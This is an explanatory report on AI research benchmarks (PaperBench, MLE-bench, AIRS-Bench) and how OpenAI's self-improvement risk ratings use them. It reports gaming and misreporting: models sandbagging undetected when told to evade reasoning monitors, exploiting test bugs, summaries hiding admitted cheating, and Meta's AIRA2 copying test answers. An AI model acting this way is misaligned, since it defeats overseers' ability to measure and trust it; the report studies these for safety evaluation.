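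Code-Dev scores are much higher than full ones because Code-Dev grades only the code requirements. With IterativeAgent, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full test. In the invented rubric, if the judge grades only the three code requirements, the failed result no longer counts and the comparison branch scores 1. The method branch still scores 0.75, and the total rises from 60% to 90%.

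Code-Dev scores don't closely track full PaperBench scores. For o1, the correlation between the two was 0.48, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. Differences in Code-Dev scores therefore accounted for about 23% of the variation in full scores (0.48 squared). Starace and colleagues describe Code-Dev as a preliminary and noisy indication of how an agent would do on the full test. Code-Dev grades also depend entirely on the type of requirement that the o3-mini judge gets wrong most often.

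### Scores in 2026

The highest scores now come from Code-Dev. Qwen, the AI team of the Chinese company Alibaba, published these in August 2026 with its model Qwen3.8:

| Model | Developer | Code-Dev score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 90.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 88.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 80.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 64.8% |

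Qwen's results table labels the row "PaperBench", and a footnote explains that the team used Code-Dev. The closest 2025 comparison for Qwen's 93.0% is therefore o1's 43.4%, not Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 21.0% on the full test. Even that comparison is inexact, because Qwen used a different scaffold and had Claude Opus 4.6 do the grading. The improvement in writing research code is still very large, and the best models score well above the 72.4% that human experts achieved on the code requirements of three papers.

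Scaffold developers have made similar comparisons. *DeepCode* (2025) describes a system that scored 75.9% on those three papers, above the human 72.4%, and presents this as surpassing expert performance. But the humans had to both write and run their experiments, and Code-Dev gives no credit for the time they spent running them.

*ReproAgent* (2026) describes a rival system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and compares its Code-Dev score of 73.7% with 19.8% for BasicAgent. The 19.8% is the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the full test. That model scored 35.4% on the code requirements alone, so at least 15 points of the reported 54-point gain come from comparing two different tests.

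OpenAI's system cards are the place to look for current models' scores on the full test, although OpenAI has used a 10-paper version there. Researchers at the company UniPat AI have built a successor, *PaperBenchX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026), with 93 tasks in other fields, such as antenna design, chemistry and robotics. As in PaperBench, they reran every submission on a clean system, and they graded only what the rerun produced. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, averaged 59.1% but scored above 90% on only 13 tasks. It scored 72.7% on building the scientific models and 52.8% on showing that the results supported the paper's claim. PaperBenchX scores can't be converted into PaperBench scores because the tasks differ too much, but strong models in late 2026 were still much better at setting up an experiment than at reproducing its findings.

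### Memorised papers and held-out ones

The original code for almost all of the 20 papers is online. The blacklist stops an agent from looking it up during the test, but a model may remember it from training. Starace and colleagues thought this mostly did not affect the models they tested, because the papers were so recent, but warned that it could affect later models. They noted that the original code is often incomplete or buggy and lacks the required script, so copying it would not earn full marks. Code-Dev requires no working script, so remembered code is more useful there. OpenAI also published the rubrics, so a model trained since April 2025 may have seen the grading requirements.

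OpenAI has some protection against this because it keeps a set of held-out papers for internal use. If a model did much better on the 20 published papers than on the held-out ones, OpenAI's researchers would have reason to suspect memorisation. Outside developers cannot make this check because they have only the published papers. Wu and colleagues were stricter with their successor test, publishing 12 of its 93 tasks and keeping the rest hidden.

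## The stated safety purpose and how scores enter risk decisions

The MLE-bench and PaperBench papers present their tests partly as warnings of how close AI is to speeding up its own development. OpenAI has since used versions of both tests in the risk assessments it publishes with new models. Those assessments now cover two years, long enough to check whether the scores have affected any decision.

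### The reasons in the papers

Chan and colleagues begin their ethics statement by listing the benefits they expect from AI agents that do research: faster work in healthcare and climate science, help in making AI models safe, and economic growth through new products. Starace and colleagues consider safety research the most important example. The same ability is also dangerous, since an agent that can run safety experiments can also run experiments that make the next model stronger.

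Starace and colleagues share the MLE-bench team's worry that innovation could outrun people's understanding of it, and they distinguish replicating research from improving on it. Replication reproduces what people already know, but a system that can also refine published methods could help build more capable systems, and companies might then introduce new models with little time for risk assessment, governance or safety work. PaperBench tests only replication, so a high score would show a skill that this danger requires but would not establish the danger itself. The team claims only that a high-scoring model would have "a non-trivial capacity" for open-ended research tasks.

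Neither paper names a score that should cause alarm. Chan and colleagues refer to a model that solves "a large fraction" of MLE-bench, and Starace and colleagues to "high performance" on PaperBench. Chan and colleagues also mention that models were already close to the maximum on many coding tests yet had not automated the job of a software engineer, which is a reason not to read too much into any score. They still thought it important to start measuring early, because scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software, had risen steadily and MLE-bench scores might do the same.

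Both papers also name the category in each company's safety policy where the scores could be used: model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, autonomous capabilities in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and machine-learning research and development in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These were suggestions from OpenAI's researchers and did not commit the other companies to anything.

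A public test can provide the transparency that the MLE-bench team wanted because outsiders can run it on any model they have access to, and companies can report their scores on a common scale. Both work best for models that a company has already released. But the acceleration that Chan and colleagues worried about would start inside a company, with a model that the public cannot yet use. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-6 Astra internally before releasing it in September 2026 and drew on that experience to design the public safeguards. When a company publishes a report on release day, its researchers may already have been using the model in their work.

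### What High and Critical mean

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets danger thresholds for its models and the safeguards that each threshold triggers. The first version, from December 2023, rated models from Low to Critical in several categories. For model autonomy, a model reached High if it could carry out open-ended, novel machine-learning tasks on a production codebase, as a significant step towards improving itself. Chan and colleagues seem to have had this threshold in mind when they linked a high MLE-bench score to open-ended tasks.

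Model autonomy also covered abilities that have little to do with research. For instance, a model could reach Critical by surviving and copying itself without human help. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was Medium or lower after safeguards, and could continue developing it only if the risk was High or lower.

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced model autonomy with a narrower category, AI Self-improvement, and dropped the Low and Medium levels. That version of the framework defines the two remaining levels by the model's effect on research:

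| Level | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
| Critical | The model can fully automate AI research. The evidence would be either a superhuman research agent or a full generation of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

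The new definitions are easier to picture than the old ones but harder to test. A medal rate of 40% does not convert into a number of assistants. An agent might win many Kaggle medals and still be little help to a researcher whose experiment depends on an unfamiliar internal system. Someone therefore has to judge whether the scores imply the effect that the threshold describes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the last steps of that process. The company's Safety Advisory Group draws on an internal report on the safeguards to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for release. The published card is a summary that leaves out details that could help attackers. The same leaders have also set a date for an automated AI researcher.

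### A category where scores do change the rating

OpenAI's biological tests are a working example of how scores inform a risk decision. The company uses four of them to judge whether a model could help a novice create a known biological threat. Each has an "indicative threshold", which informs the decision but does not settle it. GPT-6 Astra refused many of the questions, so OpenAI also calculated an adjusted score that counts each refusal as a success.

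| Test | Threshold | Score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI bases the thresholds on human performance. For TroubleshootingBench, it had 12 experts with PhDs take the test and used their 80th percentile score as the threshold. GPT-6 Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, although it said that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

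OpenAI's cybersecurity tests for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, worked in a similar way. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 96.7% of an internal set of hacking challenges, which was above the threshold for High, and OpenAI rated the model High.

### Two years of ratings

The ratings for AI research followed a different course. OpenAI's published ratings for the main models since MLE-bench came out are:

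| Model | Date | Category | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Model autonomy | Low |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | Model autonomy | Medium |
| o3 | April 2025 | AI Self-improvement | Below High |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | AI Self-improvement | Below High |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | AI Self-improvement | Below High |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | AI Self-improvement | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | AI Self-improvement | Below High |
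| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | AI Self-improvement | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | AI Self-improvement | High |

The rating rose to Medium in January 2025 because o3-mini was better at coding and research engineering. The framework at the time still allowed the model's release at that rating. From December 2024 to September 2026, no rating in this table required stronger safeguards, regardless of the models' scores on MLE-bench or PaperBench.

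OpenAI wrote in the o1 system card that it used MLE-bench "to benchmark our progress towards model self-improvement". The phrase could mean that the company was monitoring a hazard, and its appearance in the part of the card that assesses risk from model autonomy supports this reading. But "our progress" could also mean progress towards a goal, and ten months later OpenAI announced that it did want to achieve model self-improvement.

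The later cards contain a little more evidence for the second reading. OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "showing useful ability" in a self-improvement test and noted that research debugging "remains not fully solved". A company would use such words for a skill it hopes to improve. For the biological tests, OpenAI mostly reports whether the model passed a threshold. Word choice is weak evidence about motive, though, and a company that both wanted and feared self-improvement could have written all of these sentences. The first reading better fits where the o1 phrase appears, while the second better fits what OpenAI has since said about its goals.

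### How the two tests left the risk assessment

For GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI used four tests of AI self-improvement: a test on pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's own code; a 30-competition version of MLE-bench; a 10-paper version of PaperBench; and OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a set of questions about problems that had held up OpenAI's own projects. By July 2026 none of the four remained in its earlier form. OpenAI explained that it wanted more realistic, end-to-end tasks, and that its existing tests had problems:

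| Test | Change by July 2026 | Reason given in the self-improvement section |
|---|---|---|
| Monorepo-Bench, a test of making requested code changes | Dropped | Models were close to the maximum score |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Dropped | Models could not solve some problems under the test conditions |
| MLE-bench | Replaced by MLE-Bench Revised | Some tasks were too easy or gave little information |
| PaperBench | Not in the suite | None |

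PaperBench was meant to help people monitor and forecast AI's ability to do AI research. It is harder to use for this now that OpenAI's cards for its newest models, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, no longer include a PaperBench score, even on the 10-paper version. The recent published scores for leading models are mostly on the cheaper Code-Dev variant.

If Monorepo-Bench was meant to warn of a dangerous ability, a score close to the maximum should have counted as the warning. OpenAI instead responded to such scores by replacing the test with a harder one, and it rated GPT-5.6 Sol below High. This can be justified, because a mid-career research engineer does much more than write requested code changes, so a model could master the test without reaching the High threshold. But in that case, Monorepo-Bench could only have been useful for ruling High out, because a high score could not show that a model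 had reached it.

### The replacement suite

Only one of the five tests in the new suite, MLE-Bench Revised, is based on either of the two published tests. OpenAI kept the most informative tasks from the original and replaced the others with problems from 2025 and 2026, for a total of 72 tasks. One of the new problems is the Arc Institute's 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge.

OpenAI also changed the rules to let an agent submit up to three times and see its score on the hidden test after each submission. In the original, the agent never saw that score. For the new scoring, OpenAI first runs a system that uses extra computing power to produce a collection of strong solutions, then scores an ordinary attempt by its percentile in that collection. An attempt that beat 90 of 200 solutions would score 45%.

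The revised score compares one AI attempt with other AI attempts that used more computing power, instead of with the people who entered each competition. It does not measure whether the agent would have beaten human entrants, and outsiders cannot compare it with the medal rates other developers publish. OpenAI considers the revised version more informative than the original, but closer to its maximum score.

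The other four tests are closer to the work an AI company does. In the first, the Internal Research Debugging Evaluation, a model must find the causes of 41 real bugs in OpenAI's experiments that each took experienced researchers hours or days. Six tasks test whether it can rediscover misbehaviour that researchers had found in real experiments, without being told what to look for. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of growing research ability, because it takes a lot of searching but no new infrastructure. In KernelGen 1P, an agent writes kernels for OpenAI's own hardware and tries to make them run faster. Kernels are the small programs that do the heavy calculation on a chip.

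In the NanoGPT test, the agent gets one high-end GPU and tries to train a small language model to a target quality as quickly as possible. The score is the share of the baseline training time that it saves:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

If the baseline took 40 minutes and the agent took 18, the agent would score 55%. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which would be about 11 minutes with the same hypothetical baseline.

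PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent five hours and one GPU to improve an existing model's performance on a chosen benchmark. There are 12 tasks, which combine three models with four benchmarks. The score measures how much of the distance it covers between the raw model and a professionally tuned version:

score = (agent's result − raw model's result) / (tuned version's result − raw model's result)

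If the raw model got 20% of the questions right, the tuned version 60% and the agent's version 50%, the score would be 0.75. A score can't go below 0 or above 1, and a second AI model sets it to 0 if it finds that the agent cheated, for example by training on the test questions.

These tests resemble daily work at an AI company more closely than Kaggle competitions do, and Chan and colleagues asked for such tests in 2024. But outsiders are less able to check the results, because two of the five tests depend on OpenAI's internal experiments and hardware.

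### The grounds for ruling High out

OpenAI gave mainly qualitative reasons for its risk decision on GPT-5.6 Sol. The model solved only some of the hard debugging tasks. It improved on its predecessor in the NanoGPT test, but OpenAI noted that a small training run does not show that a model can design and operate the largest ones. In PostTrainBench Lite, models in the GPT-5.6 family often relied on a narrow set of strategies and did not reliably plan the whole process. At higher levels of reasoning effort, they sometimes tuned too closely to the evaluation, which OpenAI called a poor research decision that also hurt performance. The written results for the five self-improvement tests include no cut-off score for High.

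METR's evaluation was the only outside evidence on self-improvement in that card. METR normally estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model can complete on its own, measured by how long a person would need. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was unreliable because the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden strategies, and the result depends heavily on how evaluators count such attempts. METR instead looked at other test results and incident reports from OpenAI, and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and development.

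METR's finding concerns full automation, which is the definition of Critical. A model reaches High when it helps as much as a good mid-career engineer, and it could give every researcher that much help while falling well short of full automation. The finding is therefore a strong reason not to rate GPT-5.6 Sol Critical, but only a weak reason not to rate it High.

The assessment of GPT-6 Astra came closer to using a numerical rule. OpenAI reported a score of 78.05% on the debugging test, which it said was below its indicative threshold for High. The card's written results do not include the threshold's value, any threshold for the other four tests, or any outside evaluation of self-improvement.

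The score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs, so the threshold must be at least 33. GPT-6 Astra may have missed it by one bug or by as many as nine, and readers cannot tell how close the model came, as they can for the biological tests. With so few tasks, a model with a true success rate of 78% would typically score two or three bugs higher or lower from one run to the next, so a second run might have crossed the threshold if it was close to the score.

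### Whether a low score is reassuring

OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do. Better prompts, more training, longer runs or a different scaffold could reveal abilities that the tests missed. In the 2024 MLE-bench results, for example, GPT-4o's medal rate depended heavily on its scaffold. A score below the threshold means only that the model did not show the ability under the conditions OpenAI tried.

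A model could also hide its ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether it would notice sandbagging, partly with Monorepo-Bench, the coding test it had dropped from the self-improvement suite. The researchers told GPT-6 Astra to do badly, and in some runs also to avoid detection. They then had a monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging.

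When the researchers told the model to evade detection, the monitor caught none of the sandbagging on Monorepo-Bench. In another test, it caught less than 11%, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which checks the model's full activity, caught 2.1% on Monorepo-Bench. The company concluded that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

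The model did this only when instructed to. When the researchers told it to underperform and mentioned that its reasoning was being monitored, but didn't ask it to hide, it did not try to disguise what it was doing. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly and found no drop in its accuracy. There is no evidence that either model held back in the self-improvement tests. Still, OpenAI has ruled out High based on scores that a model could lower without its monitors noticing.

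Scores can also overstate a model's ability. In a test called ImpossibleMLEBench, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. The model's reasoning often described its own strategy as cheating, but its summary for the user played this down or left it out. Anyone who relied on the summary would have overrated the model's engineering. The test studies honesty rather than skill, and serves a safety purpose more directly than a medal rate does.

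### The first High rating

On 17 November 2026, eleven weeks after rating GPT-6 Astra below High, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached High while GPT-6.2 Sol remained below it. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had deployed externally with that rating. The wording leaves open whether an earlier model met the threshold inside the company.

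The rating came two months after OpenAI reported that it had built its AI research intern. The two milestones are compatible, since an intern who meaningfully speeds up a researcher is still less useful than a mid-career engineer. But OpenAI judged both milestones itself, only two months apart.

The new rating had at least one visible effect on the risk assessment. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI analysed how biological and cybersecurity harms might occur and designed the safeguards around that analysis. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a contents list for a review of the new card, and the list includes a third analysis, on AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also separates the evaluations used to assess High self-improvement from "additional informational assessments", which the two previous cards did not do for self-improvement. A score on MLE-bench or any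 other public test therefore has a formal part in the rating only if it belongs to the first group.

The effect on safeguards is harder to isolate because both new models also reached Critical for cybersecurity, a rating that already brings strict controls. When GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach it, OpenAI encrypted the stored versions of the model, monitored its activity and reasoning whenever it used tools, and required it to pass alignment tests before staff could use it. The company paused internal work that did not comply. Several of these measures would also help against a model that tried to interfere with AI research.

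GPT-6.2 Sol has the Critical cybersecurity rating but not the High self-improvement rating, so any safeguard that applies only to GPT-6.2 Astra might be due to the new self-improvement rating. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, however, OpenAI announced its "strongest safeguards yet" for both models together, which does not show what that rating added.

This is therefore the only model for which a score on MLE-bench or PaperBench could have triggered a safeguard. Every earlier release in the table had a rating that required no extra protection, and PaperBench had been out of the suite for months. If MLE-Bench Revised contributed to the November rating, it was one of several tests, and the company's leaders made the decision.

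Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards in detail, gave OpenAI credit for "admitting this rather than dodging", and accepted that the extra monitoring and alignment checks had some value, but doubted they would be enough when it mattered most. The review also notes that, according to the card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both findings make the next self-improvement scores harder to interpret.

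## How a published test becomes a progress target

Other developers used MLE-bench to build better agents while OpenAI was using it to assess the risk from its models. OpenAI had published what a team needs to raise the score, including the tasks, the answers and the grading program. Meta has documented this work in detail, first with two agents built to do well on MLE-bench and then with a test of its own.

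### A free grader and a public ranking

Anyone can grade an MLE-bench submission on their own computer. Chan and colleagues published scripts that split each competition's data locally, so an agent's developer has the answers that the agent must not see. One command compares a file of predictions with those answers and produces a report. The agent gets no information about its score during the attempt, but its developer can check the score as soon as the attempt ends.

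With MLE-bench, a team can change one prompt, rerun the agent on the same competitions and compare the two medal rates a day or two later. If the rate has gone up, the team keeps the change and tries another. Real research rarely offers feedback like this. To learn whether an agent helps researchers, a company has to give it to them, wait weeks or months, and then work out which results they would have reached without it.

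A team that repeatedly keeps whichever version of its agent scores best can record gains that don't exist. Suppose it builds ten versions that would each win medals 40% of the time in the long run. If random error shifts each measured score by about 1.5 points, the best of the ten will typically score about 42.3%, and the team will think it has found an improvement. Chan and colleagues ask developers to run each competition at least three times and report the standard error. More runs reduce the random error, but they can't show whether a change helps with machine learning in general or only with these 75 competitions. The seven practice competitions are meant to let developers tune their agents without using those 75, but developers are free to ignore them.

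The benchmark's code page ranks agents by medal rate, and developers join the ranking by submitting grading reports from their own runs. Each new top score gives other teams a target, and a team that beats it can open a paper or product launch with the result. Developers can also train models directly on tasks of this kind, and MLE-Dojo packages more than 200 Kaggle challenges for that purpose.

### Meta takes the agent apart

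Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, focus on "methods for improving agents' performance on MLE-bench". They thought earlier teams had changed too many parts of their agents at once to know which changes had helped. So they built AIRA-dojo, a software environment where they could swap one part at a time, and described every agent as a set of operators plus a search policy.

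An operator is a step that turns existing scripts into a new one or prepares for doing so. AIRA-dojo has five, four of which come from the AIDE scaffold: drafting a script, debugging it, improving it, and memory, which chooses the past attempts that the language model reads. The fifth, crossover, combines parts of two scripts.

The search policy decides which script to work on next. AIDE's policy is greedy, since it always takes the best script so far. An evolutionary policy keeps a fixed number of scripts, picks parents with a probability proportional to their scores, and replaces the weakest scripts with the offspring. Monte Carlo tree search sometimes goes back to a weaker script that it has hardly explored. It gives every script a priority and follows the highest:

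priority = Q + c × √(ln N / n)

Here *Q* is the average score of the script and its descendants, *n* is how often the search has visited it, *N* is how often the search has visited its parent, and *c* sets the weight of exploration. Suppose *c* is 0.25 and the search has visited the parent 20 times. A script that averages 0.80 after 15 visits gets a priority of 0.91, while one that averages 0.75 after four visits gets 0.97. The search picks the script with the lower average because it may still have room to improve.

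When Toledo and colleagues kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy with the other two, the medal rate hardly changed. Switching off AIDE's memory made almost no difference either. They concluded that the operators were the bottleneck and rewrote them. They prompted the model for simple ideas at first and more complex ones after several attempts. When the model drafted or improved a script, they gave it information about only closely related attempts, to encourage variety. When it debugged, they gave it the whole history of failed repairs, so that it wouldn't undo one fix with the next. They also prompted the model to reason at length, which doubled the amount of text it produced.

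The search policy began to matter with the new operators. The best combination of operators and policy won medals in 47.7% of attempts on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions, up from 39.6%. Most of the rise came from the new operators, which added 5.7 points even with the greedy policy.

Better working conditions had a larger effect. AIDE with o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of Lite attempts in OpenAI's runs, and in 45.9% when Toledo and colleagues ran the same agent and model in AIRA-dojo. AIRA-dojo lets the agent install whatever software it needs and runs on an H200 GPU, a far bigger chip than the 24-gigabyte one in OpenAI's standard setup. These conditions raised the medal rate by more than 10 points, and the 47.7% record is only 1.8 points above the AIRA-dojo result.

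Microsoft was working on the same problem with a scaffold called R&D-Agent. Toledo and colleagues acknowledge that their results fall within the range Microsoft's team reported, and they add that the Microsoft results come from at most six runs. Their own experiments used up to 20 per competition.

They also found that over 24 hours, the scores AIDE measured on its own set-aside data kept rising, while its performance on the hidden test levelled off and then dipped slightly. The agents' medal rates would have been 9 to 13 points higher if their final scripts had been chosen by hidden test score. In a longer experiment, the best greedy agent peaked at about 53% and then got worse.

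The researchers compared their agent designs on MLE-bench Lite, the same 22 competitions on which they reported the final result. After trying many designs, they could have settled on one that merely suits those competitions, just as an agent that searches through hundreds of scripts can settle on one that merely suits its set-aside data.

### More hardware and a stricter score

*AIRA₂* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's next agent, which was designed to address three weaknesses of the first. The earlier agent could run only one experiment at a time, its own scores were misleading, and its operators allowed the model only one reply.

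To run more experiments, AIRA₂ uses eight GPUs, each with its own worker. Whenever a worker is free, a coordinating program picks a parent script and sends it out for changes, without waiting for the others. It picks parents by rank rather than by score, because scores on different competitions use different scales:

chance of picking script *i* = (N − rᵢ + 1)^(1/T) / the sum of the same term over all scripts

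*N* is the number of scripts, *rᵢ* is the script's rank, with 1 for the best, and *T* controls how often weaker scripts become the parent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues set *T* to 0.2. With three scripts, the best would become the parent 88% of the time, the middle one 12% and the worst almost never.

To get trustworthy scores, Hambardzumyan and colleagues stopped letting the agent score its own work. They used one fixed split of each competition's labelled data. The agent trains on 80%. The coordinating program scores every script on another 10%, whose answers the agent can't see, and uses the last 10% only to choose the final submission. Toledo and colleagues had blamed the late decline in performance on overfitting, meaning that the agent had tuned its scripts too closely to the data used to score them. When the split was fixed and the answers were hidden, the decline disappeared. Hambardzumyan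 and colleagues concluded that most of it had come from noise, such as lucky splits of the data and bugs that produced perfect scores.

Finally, the workers are interactive. They can inspect the data, run a small trial, read an error message and try again before submitting a script. In a competition about interactions between atoms, AIRA₂ gave its model an extra training task and the score fell. The agent read the logs, saw that training had used only 15 minutes of a nine-hour allowance, and concluded that the idea was sound but the training was too short. It trained a larger model for longer, which won a bronze medal, and then improved the script enough to win gold. None of the rival agents in the comparison had won a medal in that competition.

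Meta's team tested AIRA₂ on a subset of 30 MLE-bench competitions taken from the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI had been using that list to judge how close its models were to improving themselves. Meta's main measure was the agent's average percentile on the human leaderboard, where an agent that would have come 101st out of 1,001 scores 90%.

| Agent and model | GPUs | Hours | Average percentile | Any medal | Gold |
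|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRA₂, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 24 | 81.5% | 72.2% | 41.1% |
| AIRA₂, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 3 | 71.7% | 54.4% | 28.9% |
| AIRA₂, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 8 | 24 | 71.8% | 57.8% | 32.2% |
| AIRA₂, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1 | 24 | 56.8% | 41.1% | 20.0% |
| CobraAgent, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash | 1 | 24 | 72.7% | 78.9% | 16.7% |
| AIRA-dojo, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 1 | 24 | 39.5% | 25.8% | 8.8% |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues present AIRA₂'s average percentile of 81.5% as a new record, against 72.7% for CobraAgent, the strongest rival. That lead depends on the measure and the hardware. CobraAgent is almost seven points ahead on the medal rate, MLE-bench's main score, because it wins many bronzes, while AIRA₂ wins more golds but fewer medals overall. AIRA₂ also used eight times as many GPU hours. After three hours, when it had used about as many as CobraAgent did in a day, it was a point behind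 on the average percentile too. But Meta's agent was disadvantaged by giving up a fifth of its training data for the hidden scoring, which its rivals didn't have to do.

The team then removed one part at a time from the Gemini 3.0 version, which scored 71.8% after 24 hours. It scored 56.8% without the hidden scoring, and the same with one GPU instead of eight. It scored 68.6% without interactive workers, and 64.0% when the eight workers couldn't build on each other's scripts.

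Performance rose so smoothly with hardware and time that the researchers could fit a formula to it:

average percentile = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log(2.631t + 1) × log(4.854N + 1)

Here *t* is the number of hours, *N* is the number of workers and the logarithms are to base 10. For one worker over 24 hours the formula gives 57%, and the measured value was 56.8%. For eight workers it gives 74%, and the measured value was 71.8%. The team also used Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with one and two workers to predict its results with eight, with a typical error of 3.6 points. A company with such a formula can estimate the cost of a higher score before it pays for the hardware.

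Hambardzumyan and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the gain comes from reasoning, because a longer search also gives the model more chances to recall a winning solution from its training. They suggest using private tasks in future tests. They also raise the possibility of letting agents read every known solution and judging the agents only on whether they improve on the best one.

### A test and an agent from the same company

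AIRS-Bench applies that second standard, because its tasks ask agents to beat the best published result. Lupidi and colleagues started from a website that tracked the leading scores in machine-learning papers, built about 100 tasks from some 85 papers, and kept 20. Since some tasks measure accuracy and others measure error, the researchers convert every result to a common scale. They first take the distance between a score and a perfect score and turn it into a logarithm:

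φ(s) = −log₁₀ |s − perfect score|

normalised score = (φ(agent) − φ(worst)) / (φ(best published) − φ(worst))

The normalised score sets the worst result from any agent at 0 and the best published result at 1. If the worst agent is right 50% of the time, the best paper 95% and a new agent 90%, the new agent scores 0.70. The scale is logarithmic in the error rate, so a step from 90% to 99% counts as much as one from 99% to 99.9%, because each removes nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

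In February 2026, the agents that Lupidi and colleagues tested beat the published result on four tasks in at least one run. AIRA₂ did so on 11 tasks, but it used eight GPUs for about three days instead of one GPU for a day. Hambardzumyan and colleagues then read all the code behind the results and accepted only six of the 11.

Four of the accepted results are for predicting properties of molecules, where AIRA₂'s error was 8% to 29% lower than that of the best published methods. The other two are for forecasting demand for shared rides and identifying what a pronoun refers to. The agent achieved these results mostly by combining several known models and averaging their predictions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compare this to the way people win Kaggle competitions and don't regard it as a fundamental advance.

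The other five results had problems of varying seriousness:

- On FinQA, a set of questions about financial data, the agent downloaded the original test from the internet, extracted the answers and looked them up. It scored a perfect 1.0, against a published best of 0.78.
- On a second pronoun task, it trained on a public file that AIRS-Bench uses as its test set.
- On a programming task, it used a model that had probably seen the test problems in training.
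- On two tasks about the meaning of sentence pairs, it chose models that other people had already trained for nearly the same job.

The agent had internet access and was trying to raise its score. Nobody had told it to cheat, but on language tasks the quickest way to score higher was often to use somebody else's file. Five of its six record-beating results in language and code were tainted in some way, though Lupidi and colleagues had described the tasks as uncontaminated. The hidden scoring that protected AIRA₂ from its own errors did not help here, because copied answers also score well on hidden data.

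Meta's double role has advantages. The company published the test, built the agent and audited it, and because of the audit, the paper's abstract claims six tasks instead of 11. A developer that had looked only at the scores would have reported 11 in good faith. Insiders are also well placed to notice that a public file is really the test set.

The same people chose the tasks, the measure, the computing budget and the standard for a clean result. *AIRA₂* has 25 authors, 19 of whom also wrote AIRS-Bench. Both harnesses in the original AIRS-Bench experiments were Meta's own. Lupidi and colleagues released the public task files in AIRA-dojo's format, along with a program that converts them to MLGym's. An outside team can still enter on fair terms, but it would have to adapt to Meta's setup first and do its own audit.

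Meta also has tasks that outsiders lack. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tried to save computing time by having a language model guess which of 15 proposed scripts was most promising before the agent ran any of them. They developed the method on 40 unreleased AIRS-Bench tasks about images, video and audio, using 1,000 pairs of scripts from earlier AIRA-dojo runs. They then tested it on the 20 public tasks about text and tables. Developing a method on separate tasks is better practice than tuning an agent on the tasks used to score it, but other developers would have to write 40 tasks of their own to do the same.

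The guesses raised the average normalised score from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the language model could run small trials before choosing. With either method, the agent took about 15 hours to match the score the unaided agent reached in 24. Foster and colleagues estimate that running all 15 scripts every time and choosing from the results would have scored 0.748, so better guesses of this kind could add little. Meta now runs the whole loop internally, using old attempts on its own tasks as data for a better agent and then scoring that agent on its own test.

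### The MLE-bench leaderboard since 2024

The public race has more runners. In the 2024 paper, the best setup won medals in 16.9% of attempts on all 75 competitions, and the leaderboard now lists 17.1% for it. By October 2025 the top score was about 44%, and since then it has passed 60%. The most recent entry dates from 14 February 2026. These are some of the entries that Chan and colleagues list:

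| Agent and main model | Date | Lite (22 competitions) | All 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE, o1-preview | October 2024 | 35.9% | 17.1% |
| R&D-Agent, o1-preview | May 2025 | 48.2% | 22.4% |
| AIRA-dojo, o3 | May 2025 | 55.0% | 31.6% |
| R&D-Agent, GPT-5 | September 2025 | 68.2% | 35.1% |
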